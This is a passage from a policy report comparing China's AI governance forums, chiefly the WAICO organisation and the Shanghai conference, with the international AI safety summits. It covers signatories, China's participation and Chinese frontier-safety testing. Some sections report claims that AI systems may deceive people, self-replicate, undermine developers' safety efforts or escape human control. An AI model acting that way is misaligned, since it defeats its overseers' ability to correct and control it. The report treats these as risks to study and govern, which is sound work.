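| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | 9: the same four, plus Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa |

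The 38th signatory could raise either figure by one. The table leaves out the New Delhi declaration, which has too many endorsers for a useful comparison.

The overlap between WAICO's signatories and the summit countries is only slightly smaller than chance would produce. The 37 signatories are about 19% of the UN's 193 members. If joining WAICO had nothing to do with attending the summits, about five of the 28 Bletchley countries and 11 of the Paris countries would have signed. The actual figures are four and nine. Much of the apparent separation therefore comes from the small size of both groups.

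None of the Western countries at Bletchley has signed, nor have Japan and South Korea, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance. The two sets of forums therefore divide the rich democracies from a large group of other countries. The summits' own members are also divided, since Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya took part in the summits and have signed.

The other 33 identified signatories were absent from Bletchley because Britain chose the guests and kept the list short, not in protest. When France opened the Paris summit to many more countries, Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa endorsed its statement. All five later signed up to WAICO, so for them at least, the Chinese organisation was an addition to the summits.

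Two kinds of country missed the first summit. Lesotho, Togo and Zambia have little AI industry and were unlikely guests at a small meeting about the most advanced models. WAICO offers them training and technology, which supports the idea that it complements the summits. Russia, Belarus and Iran are on bad terms with most Western governments, and WAICO is one of the few places where they can help shape international AI policy without an invitation from a Western host. Their presence makes it easier for critics to describe WAICO as a bloc.

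Several developing countries that Britain invited to Bletchley have also not joined WAICO. India, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all attended the summit, but none has signed. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya attended too, and they did join. These are too few cases to show whether countries with a place at the summits feel less need for another forum.

### What governments say they want

Oman has given one of the fuller explanations for joining. According to Ameerudheen (2026), in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, Ali Al Shidhani, who signed for Oman, expected membership to strengthen the country's AI capabilities and give it access to the latest technology and research. He also wanted Oman to contribute to international rules. He presented the signature as part of a wider policy under which Oman had attended the UN's Global Dialogue the week before, and said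 Oman put forward its views at technology forums in both the East and the West. His account suggests that the government wants to take part in as many forums as possible.

Cambodia signed the Paris statement before joining WAICO, so it has taken part in both sets of forums. *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, links membership to the country's digital transformation and to wider international cooperation in new technologies. It also mentions safe and responsible AI, which the summits cover too.

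Ethiopia's technology ministry gave similar reasons. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes it as saying that membership reflects a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation". Pakistan put more weight on solidarity. Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026) reports that Pakistan promised to support cooperation across the Global South and backed efforts to close the AI gap between countries.

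These are public statements made around a ceremony in Shanghai, so they would leave out any wish to please China. They are also vague. Oman, for example, expects access to technology but does not say which or on what terms. Still, none of the four presents WAICO as an alternative to the summits or complains about how the summits work.

The choice of signatories also suggests that governments joined for practical help more than to form a diplomatic front. China's foreign ministry and national media identify 11 signatories from national governments, excluding diplomats posted in China. Six were responsible for technology or communications: those of Brunei, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Oman and Togo. Only China, Laos and Pakistan had their foreign ministers sign. Indonesia, which was also at Bletchley, sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent a deputy chief of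 the presidential staff. The list is partial, however, and technology ministers can have political motives too.

Hárs writes that Ethiopia and Kenya owe China so much for infrastructure that they "had little choice" but to sign. He offers no evidence that China pressured them, and debt does not reliably predict which countries joined. Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, is not among the identified signatories.

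American policy may have helped China's case. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), suggests that rapid changes in US policy, such as the short-lived export licences issued for foreign access to Anthropic's models, make China look like the more predictable partner. Her remarks appear in CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). A country that fears losing access to American models has a reason to seek a second supplier, even if it prefers the American one.

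### Why others stayed out

The United States' aim of countering Chinese influence, set out in its 2025 plan, better explains why it would avoid WAICO than its objection to the kind of governance it associates with international bodies, since WAICO has no power to regulate companies. At the UN dialogue in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

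*China's AI alliance keeps growing* reports that in August the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. The draft may change or never go out. If the United States sent and enforced it, countries like Brazil and Indonesia might have to choose between the camps, which neither WAICO's agreement nor any summit declaration requires. The rivalry would then come from American policy as well as from the design of the Chinese organisation.

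India's absence matters because India hosted the New Delhi summit and, like China, presents itself as a voice for developing countries. Hárs suggests that India stayed out because Pakistan, which used Chinese weapons in its latest armed clash with India, is a founding member, and because India tends to look to European law as a model. These are his inferences, not the Indian government's explanation. Neither fully explains the absence, because India already belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, alongside both China and Pakistan. India may also see little benefit in helping China build a rival platform for leadership of the Global South, especially five months after putting so much effort into its own summit.

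Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its dispute with China over the South China Sea. That is plausible, but Vietnam and Malaysia both signed despite their own disputes with China there, so a territorial dispute does not always keep a country from joining.

### Counterweight, practical offer or contest over norms?

Three WAICO signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to bodies such as the Partnership. The three countries' membership shows that a government can belong to both, but not what China intended. Schaefer also thinks China wants to move the Global South onto a Chinese "AI stack", the chips, cloud services and models that make up an AI system. Membership figures cannot confirm this, and purchases made after a country joins would be better evidence.

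Schaefer's doubt about WAICO's traction has held up so far. Nine more countries signed within about a month, but the eight that have been identified did little to broaden the range of members. None of the eight is in the G7 or the EU, and none had signed the Bletchley or Paris texts. Vietnam is a significant addition because of its size and growing technology industry, and Georgia because of its European ties. Still, Schaefer finds China's offer more attractive than its earlier attempts to set up technology bodies, which she says have not been very successful.

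Johanna Costigan's point that China's offers appeal to countries without frontier laboratories fits the list of signatories better, although she was not writing specifically about WAICO. Apart from China, almost all the signatories lack such laboratories. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW also says China has made inroads in Southeast Asia by helping with AI capacity, and seven of that region's 11 countries have signed.

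But most countries without frontier laboratories have not joined. Costigan's argument explains why a government might find the offer attractive, but not why Zambia accepted it and Rwanda did not. She also expects China to find it harder to claim that it belongs to the developing world as its economic power grows, and doubts that it would put its promises of equality and cultural diversity ahead of its political interests. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's work on a language model built from its own government data and the languages of its ethnic minorities.

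The CEIAS collection contains conflicting views about norms. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese strategy to compete directly with the EU for influence over how the world governs AI. He thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing existing bodies, by training officials, setting technical standards and building lasting networks. Its members can then promote China's approach in more influential places. He considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now, but wants Europe to watch which states follow Serbia.

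Georgia had already signed by the time CEIAS published Caster's comment on 4 August. It had also signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI in 2024, so a government's signature is weak evidence of which norms it prefers. The signatories include Brazil, Senegal and South Africa, which hold competitive elections, as well as one-party states such as Cuba and Laos. This mix weakens the idea that WAICO is a club of authoritarian governments, but not Caster's argument, because a varied membership would spread China's approach more widely than a group of its allies could. His argument depends on members changing their laws, their standards or their positions in other forums after joining.

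Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it may be wrong to start by treating it mainly as a norm-setting body. She expects norms to spread, if they do, more through infrastructure and Chinese models than through documents. The signatories' own statements are closer to her account than to Caster's, because they are much more about technology and capability than about the content of any rules.

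Officially, China welcomes everyone. Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited "all parties" a month before the signing, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). The ministry repeated the invitation in October, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026). The agreement formally opens membership to all states and lets the Council grant observer status to non-members and other intergovernmental organisations, as SESEC reports. A European government could therefore follow the work without joining.

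In practice, China has directed the invitation mainly at the Global South. In October, its spokesperson answered a question by discussing the needs of developing countries, then appealed for more members. Hárs argues that such language may lead richer countries to think the organisation is not meant for them. He adds that the founding agreement was still not public two days after the signing, so governments outside the first round of invitations had little chance to study it beforehand.

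The count is consistent with an organisation that is legally open but has so far attracted countries on one side of a political divide. It is not evidence of how China would respond if the United States or Japan applied, and nobody can test whether the Council would admit critics of China until the agreement is in force and the Council exists.

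## Did China reduce its part in the summits as its own forums grew?

WAICO does not require its signatories, including China, to give up the AI summits. But if China were building a substitute for the summits, it would probably in time send more junior people to them, endorse fewer texts or stay away. Its participation did not clearly decline up to the New Delhi summit. This evidence is limited, though, because there have been only four summits, all held before governments signed WAICO's founding agreement.

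### The record at four summits

| Summit | Head of China's delegation | Did China endorse the government text? | China's forums at the summit | What China had built by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Yes | Wu introduced the Initiative | The Initiative |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Not identified | No | None known | The Initiative; its first ministerial meeting in Shanghai was six weeks away |
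| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier | Yes | The government text named the 2025 World AI Conference | A ministerial meeting at the conference |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not identified | Yes | The government text named none of them | The 2025 Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO |

China was not part of the leaders' session that produced the Seoul Declaration. It took part in the ministers' meeting the next day but declined the ministers' statement. India's official list of endorsers for the New Delhi summit includes China, but the list doesn't show whom each country sent.

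China endorsed the summit texts in Paris and New Delhi, after its own forums had grown. If it had been moving its effort from the summits to Shanghai, its support for those texts should have fallen. Its only refusal came earlier, at Seoul, when it had a statement of principles and a ministerial meeting in preparation. China might have held back there to save its support for its own meeting in July, but then it should have been even less willing to sign in Paris, after that meeting had taken place, and in New Delhi, nearly seven months after it proposed WAICO.

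Endorsing a declaration takes little effort, especially one as loose as New Delhi's, so the rank of the delegation is a better measure of effort. That rank rose between Bletchley, where China sent Wu, a deputy minister, and Paris, where Zhang went as Xi Jinping's special representative. Zhang was one of four vice-premiers and a member of the Politburo. This is the clearest evidence against substitution, but it comes from only two summits.

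A junior delegation in New Delhi also would not have shown whether China had reduced its part in the summits. The summit opened on 16 February, the day before Chinese New Year, when senior officials have good reason to stay at home.

China has raised its level of representation faster at its own event, which the premier attended in 2024 and Xi in 2026, than at the summits. Some difference in rank between Shanghai and a summit abroad is to be expected, because leaders often open events in their own country. Still, China has clearly added more effort at home than at the summits. It could do so without reducing its effort at the summits, because it has the resources for both.

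Up to February 2026, China's part in the summits therefore seems largely unrelated to the growth of its own forums. That could change later, since China's strongest candidate to replace the summits did not exist until July.

### Why China might sign one text and refuse another

Relations with the host seem to explain only some of China's choices. They fit the Paris summit well, since Xi had made a state visit to France in May 2024, when the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI. Seoul is harder to explain this way. Premier Li Qiang travelled there within a week of the AI summit for talks with the leaders of South Korea and Japan, so relations were good enough for a visit at a much higher level. Britain, the co-host, had obtained China's endorsement at Bletchley only six months earlier. New Delhi also fits poorly, because China endorsed the declaration there although India competes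 with it for leadership of the Global South.

The content of the texts is a better explanation. At Seoul, ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, which went further than Bletchley's general promise to identify and understand such risks. A government that wanted to keep control of decisions about its own models could accept the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one. The Paris and New Delhi texts gave more space to access and development, subjects China had been promoting since 2023. China has not given this reason for its refusal at Seoul, so the explanation is an inference.

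The United States endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one. Basu recalls that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that America's priority was to win the AI race, and treated concerns about safety as a hindrance. A year later in New Delhi, the US delegation promoted American chips and software, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The difference between the two texts is enough to explain why the American position changed, and a single Chinese refusal may likewise reflect the wording of a text rather than a retreat from the summits.

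### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France brought governments and companies together for another declaration, outside the summit series. The French presidency published its version of the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), includes a list of signatories. Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Neither China nor the United States signed, and none of the companies is Chinese.

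The Paris Call is closer in subject to Bletchley than the New Delhi declaration was. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and loss of human control. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format that allows comparison. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

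The commitments have many exceptions. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

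China's absence could mean that it is leaving frontier safety to others while it builds WAICO. On the day of the signing, its foreign ministry promised to get the organisation running. But the published text does not record who was invited, and many other governments did not sign either, including Germany and Italy, which are both in the G7. Of the five main past and future hosts of the AI summits, Britain and France signed, but South Korea, India and Switzerland did not. Switzerland is about to host a summit, so a missing signature is not enough to show that a country is withdrawing from the series.

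None of the 37 identified WAICO signatories signed the Call. So few governments signed the Call that this could easily be chance rather than a division into camps. Nine UN members picked at random would include no WAICO signatory about one time in seven.

The Call's subject may not have deterred China, whose 2025 Action Plan had asked governments to test AI systems and share information about threats. China may have been less willing to accept the provisions on independent evaluators and whistleblowers, which would let people outside the government examine or expose what Chinese developers do.

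The Paris summit's statement of February 2025 named the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Call mentions neither the conference nor WAICO, though it lists several earlier efforts on which it builds, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' promises at Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting. The tie between the two sets of forums has weakened, this time in a text that China did not sign, so if the forums do drift apart, China may not be entirely responsible.

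### APEC in Shenzhen

On 18 and 19 November, China chaired the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, with the United States present. APEC's 21 economies account for more than half of the world's business activity (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Xi had announced at the 2025 meeting in South Korea that AI would be on the agenda in Shenzhen. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, suggested then that China's chairmanship could make APEC more relevant to AI governance, and noted that APEC's discussions centred more on developing AI than on making it safe.

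That held in 2026, when members of the forum China hosted in Chengdu in July encouraged one another to exchange good practice on secure infrastructure, widen access to training and support open-source models with strong security safeguards. APEC (2026) also committed to policy dialogues on AI during meetings of its digital economy group, which gives the subject a regular place after China's year as chair. The members praised "market-oriented" policies, language that suits the United States at least as well as China. The state broadcaster CCTV presented Shanghai and Chengdu as successive steps in the same work, from principles to training and projects.

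The leaders were more guarded. The innovation section of the Shenzhen Outlook, the joint text of APEC's leaders, uses the term "AI" only in the name of the APEC AI Initiative, a plan for 2026–2030 that the group had adopted the year before. Otherwise it refers to "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese version published by Xinhua is a little more direct, warning against the malicious misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies" where the English has "digital and emerging technologies".

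China apparently wanted APEC to say more about AI safety than it did. Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials, said on 17 November that members had reached an important consensus on AI and were focused on deploying it safely, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reported the same day that China was seeking support for a statement linking wider use of AI with safeguards. The leaders then endorsed a statement on technology and jobs, in which they promised retraining, better digital access and protection of workers' rights but did not address the safety of AI models. If this statement came from China's proposal, most of the safeguards were dropped.

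WAICO does not appear in the Chengdu statement, the Shenzhen Outlook or the statement on jobs. Xi had promoted the organisation at the previous APEC meeting, when it was only a proposal. In Shenzhen he announced measures including 20 million dollars for APEC projects, a research centre and new institutions for cooperation in areas such as digital technology and clean energy. Xinhua's *Xi announces measures to consistently support Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2026) does not list WAICO among them.

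China had not lost interest in WAICO. Three days before APEC's leaders met, *Riding the wave of innovation*, a Xinhua feature on Xi's plans for the region, called WAICO a public good for improving global AI governance (Xiong, 2026). In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi asked APEC's members for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation (Xi, 2026). The purposes in WAICO's founding agreement include almost the same words, though such wording is common in Chinese diplomacy and few delegates will have noticed the similarity.

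APEC's membership probably explains why the joint texts do not mention WAICO. Only six of APEC's 21 economies are among WAICO's identified signatories (Brunei, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam). APEC decides by consensus, so the United States would have had to accept any mention. Donald Trump told the meeting that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and that same week his government tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, as Castillo and Kurtenbach report. It is not known whether China proposed a reference to WAICO.

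China put a year's work into APEC, a forum it does not control, and accepted joint texts that did nothing for its own organisation. This counts against the idea that it now wants to discuss AI only where it sets the terms. It is weaker evidence about the AI summits, because China had to hold the APEC meeting as that year's chair, and any chair needs a text that everyone will accept. APEC also gives China access to the American president, an obvious attraction that has nothing to do with AI.

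### What China has indicated about Geneva

China has said little about its plans for the next AI summit. Neither the Chair's Statement from Shanghai nor the Shenzhen Outlook mentions it. Geneva in June 2027 will be the first summit since WAICO's founding, so it will be a fairer test than the previous four. If a minister or vice-premier leads China's delegation, that would suggest that the new organisation has not displaced the summits. A junior official would be harder to explain than in New Delhi because there is no New Year holiday in June, although preparations for the Shanghai conference may keep senior people busy. If China also declined a declaration much like the ones it accepted in Paris and New Delhi, the text would not explain the refusal, and the more likely reason would be that China was replacing the summits with its own forums.

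## Do the Chinese forums address the dangers the first summit was called to discuss?

Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss the severe harm frontier AI might do, especially if people used it for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or lost control of it. Scientists discuss these dangers at the World AI Conference every year, and a few Chinese laboratories test models for them. In 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the conference about loss of control. But the governments that attend have agreed on almost nothing specific about the risks of frontier AI.

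### What scientists discuss in Shanghai

In July 2025, just before the conference, leading AI researchers from China and the West met in Shanghai and signed a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. They warned that future systems may deceive people and escape human control. They wanted developers to give assurance that their systems are safe, and they called for global "red lines", things an AI system must never do, with compliance that outsiders could verify. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, found the statement more urgent than the group's earlier ones, which had mostly placed the danger in the future. This one said that some systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' safety efforts.

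Concordia AI found that the Consensus largely echoed what the group had said before, so Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* overstates its novelty by calling it the first global appeal to keep AI under human control. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists earlier meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and a later one in London. Because the scientists hold the same discussion in different cities, the Consensus is better evidence of their views than of what the Shanghai conference does.

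The conference programme has included some discussion of these dangers. In 2025 one of its main sessions dealt explicitly with safety for the first time. Yu Xiaohui, the head of the government institute CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In another main session Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, said that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond human control. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among the more than 100 held that year, compared with 15 in 2024.

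Concordia AI has run one of these forums each year since 2024. According to Concordia AI, Bengio spoke at the first, which covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. He spoke again in 2026, when the topics included open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Brian Tse, the group's chief executive, told Sixth Tone that many experts at the 2026 forums feared misuse was developing faster than society's defences (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*).

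A closed session on 18 July 2026 came closest to the subject of the Bletchley summit. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers presented safety tests and a scale for rating how well organisations manage AI safety. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards, but the university reports no agreement and no promise from any government or company.

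Still, the session brought British, American and Chinese specialists together to discuss frontier AI, which the second day at Bletchley had not done.

### China's version of a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the closed session. It is a network of universities and research centres that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its members launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same researchers in AI Frontiers, reported that it had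 no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA partly to the Bletchley summit, where the presence of senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. They also point out that China, which normally prefers to work through the United Nations, was willing to discuss frontier risk outside it through CnAISDA. This is fairly good evidence that the summits and Shanghai's safety sessions support each other, at least among experts.

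### What Chinese companies have promised

In Shanghai in 2025, CnAISDA released an updated version of the commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The companies promise to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The sixth commitment now mentions preventing risks in "frontier fields", but does not define those risks. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international dialogue.

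Accounts differ over whether DeepSeek signed the new version. Concordia AI counts five new companies on top of the original 17, which included DeepSeek, for a total of 22. AI Frontiers says DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

It is also hard to tell what the companies have done. CAICT published summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show how any particular company manages safety. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul promises had fulfilled them, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere.

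The report by Graylin and colleagues includes differing impressions from two American visitors to the 2026 conference. Alvin Wang Graylin heard that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control over AI is largely absent from their priorities. He writes that regulators are mainly concerned with information security and political content. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of institutions with the skills to test frontier models. The two accounts are compatible because Graylin is mostly describing companies and Triolo is mostly describing research institutes.

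Companies may have begun to do more since then. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for September and October 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. These steps fit the commitments, but the companies could also have taken them to satisfy regulators or customers.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

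Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, went further than the companies' commitments. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, that covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception by AI models and self-replication. The framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. If a model passes a yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control its deployment. If it passes a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

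The laboratory and Concordia AI then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models, none of which crossed a red line. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added practical ways to reduce the risks. The laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so a product of the Bletchley process was already in use in Shanghai.

Triolo thinks the laboratory's role is limited because it builds frontier models itself, so it would be judging its competitors. He also found little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

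Concordia AI's risk monitor tracks models over time. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its first edition covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The monitor uses benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to score each model's dangerous capabilities and safety, and rates very capable, poorly safeguarded models as the riskiest. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

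The last of these figures needs the most caution. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. A poor score on an honesty test is a reason to worry, but it does not mean anyone has lost control of the model.

Concordia AI's later results were worse. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched a second version of the monitor at the Shanghai conference on 19 July and then reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold, though some of that increase could come from changes between the two versions.

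Much of what is known abroad about safety work at the conference comes from Concordia AI. The group also hosts a forum there, helped write the laboratory's framework and runs the monitor. Its reports are detailed and often critical of Chinese practice, but it has an interest in showing that the field matters.

### Xi on loss of control

In his 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for constant work to "forestall loss of control". Both quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the speech leaves out the phrase "loss of control" and says more mildly that AI should always be "under human control".

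Xi's remark stands out mainly because it came from China's top leader. Other Chinese officials had used strong language before. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.

Xi's speech at the conference contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In January he raised the danger at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day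 before the speech, used a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement. However, Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which Arcesati thinks may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives more weight to where in the speech the remarks came. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place and asked for an early warning system. Lu thinks Chinese leaders saw little urgency while their country's models lagged. She argues that now those models are approaching the frontier, China needs to address other countries' fears if it wants to lead. But she writes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build products on.

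Arcesati's caution about Xi's meaning seems right, but Xi's motive may matter less than what his officials do next. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI. The same month, the national standards committee TC260 issued the third version of its AI safety framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version, issued a year earlier, discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. Kendra Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on which models Chinese companies may publish. Such rules would do more about frontier risk than anything governments have agreed in Shanghai.

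### What governments have agreed

The texts from China's forums commit governments to very little on frontier risk. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) promotes safety, reliability and controllability in general terms. Risk prevention was on the agenda of the 2025 ministers' meeting, but Concordia AI noted that the official account did not emphasise it. Point 10 of the 2025 Action Plan calls for testing and sharing threat information but makes no one responsible for either. WAICO's founding agreement lists addressing AI's risks among the organisation's purposes, but neither it nor the other texts require governments to test models.

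This is not surprising, because many of the governments concerned have no frontier developer to regulate. China does, and it has taken the subject up with the United States, the other country that matters most. The two countries launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. The dialogue is separate from both the summits and China's forums, and other countries hear the results afterwards.

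### What remains of the summits' safety work

The promises companies made at Seoul have had mixed results. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a less encouraging assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies and found them weakest on existential safety. The reviewers judged that the companies' measures would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, nor did xAI in the United States or Mistral in France.

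The scientific report has fared better. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with Bengio as chair and Britain's AI Security Institute as secretariat. Over 30 countries and international organisations back it, according to Liu and Yuan (2026) in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the report, which cites China's safety framework and the commitments of the original 17 companies, according to Xu (2026) in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several dangers had been only theoretical until that year. The report found that ways of reducing the risks were not keeping up.

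The institutes also continue, though some have changed their names and priorities. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Singer and colleagues considered its future uncertain in 2025. Several institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Kenya, which later signed up to WAICO, was one of its first members, but China was not. Britain's institute, UK AISI, still publishes test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience.

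### Talk in Shanghai, drift at the summits

Critics can fairly say that the Shanghai conference discusses safety without creating obligations. The summits' promises are also voluntary, but some are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company that signed at Seoul has produced its safety framework, and compare that framework with what the company does. The Chinese commitments do not define frontier risk, so it is hard to say what would break them.

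Critics could say that the summits dropped the subject themselves, most obviously in the New Delhi declaration. But the New Delhi programme included a safety session, where Bengio presented his findings to a panel with Singapore's digital minister and the director of Britain's institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026). The report and the institutes have their own staff, so their work can continue even when a new host has different priorities. They still rely heavily on Britain, which runs the best-known institute and the report's secretariat.

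The function test gives a different answer for each kind of work.

| Work on frontier risk | Do the Chinese forums duplicate it, fill a gap or leave it undone? |
|---|---|
| Discussion among scientists | Some duplication, often by the same people, but with much better access to Chinese experts and officials |
| Company promises | Fill a gap, since the Chinese commitments reach companies that did not sign at Seoul, though in vaguer terms |
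| Testing of models | Partly fill a gap: Chinese institutes test models, but apparently without power over developers |
| International scientific assessment | Leave it to the summits' report, to which Chinese experts contribute |
| Limits agreed between governments | Leave it undone, as the summits largely have |

Testing offers the best chance of joining the two sides' work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety. At its first meeting in March 2026, he suggested looking for ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai raised, unprompted, the similar idea of an international standard for safety testing modelled on the IAEA's work. But countries would first need to trust each other's testers, and many of Graylin's contacts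 doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement.

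## Do these forums lead to the United Nations or around it?

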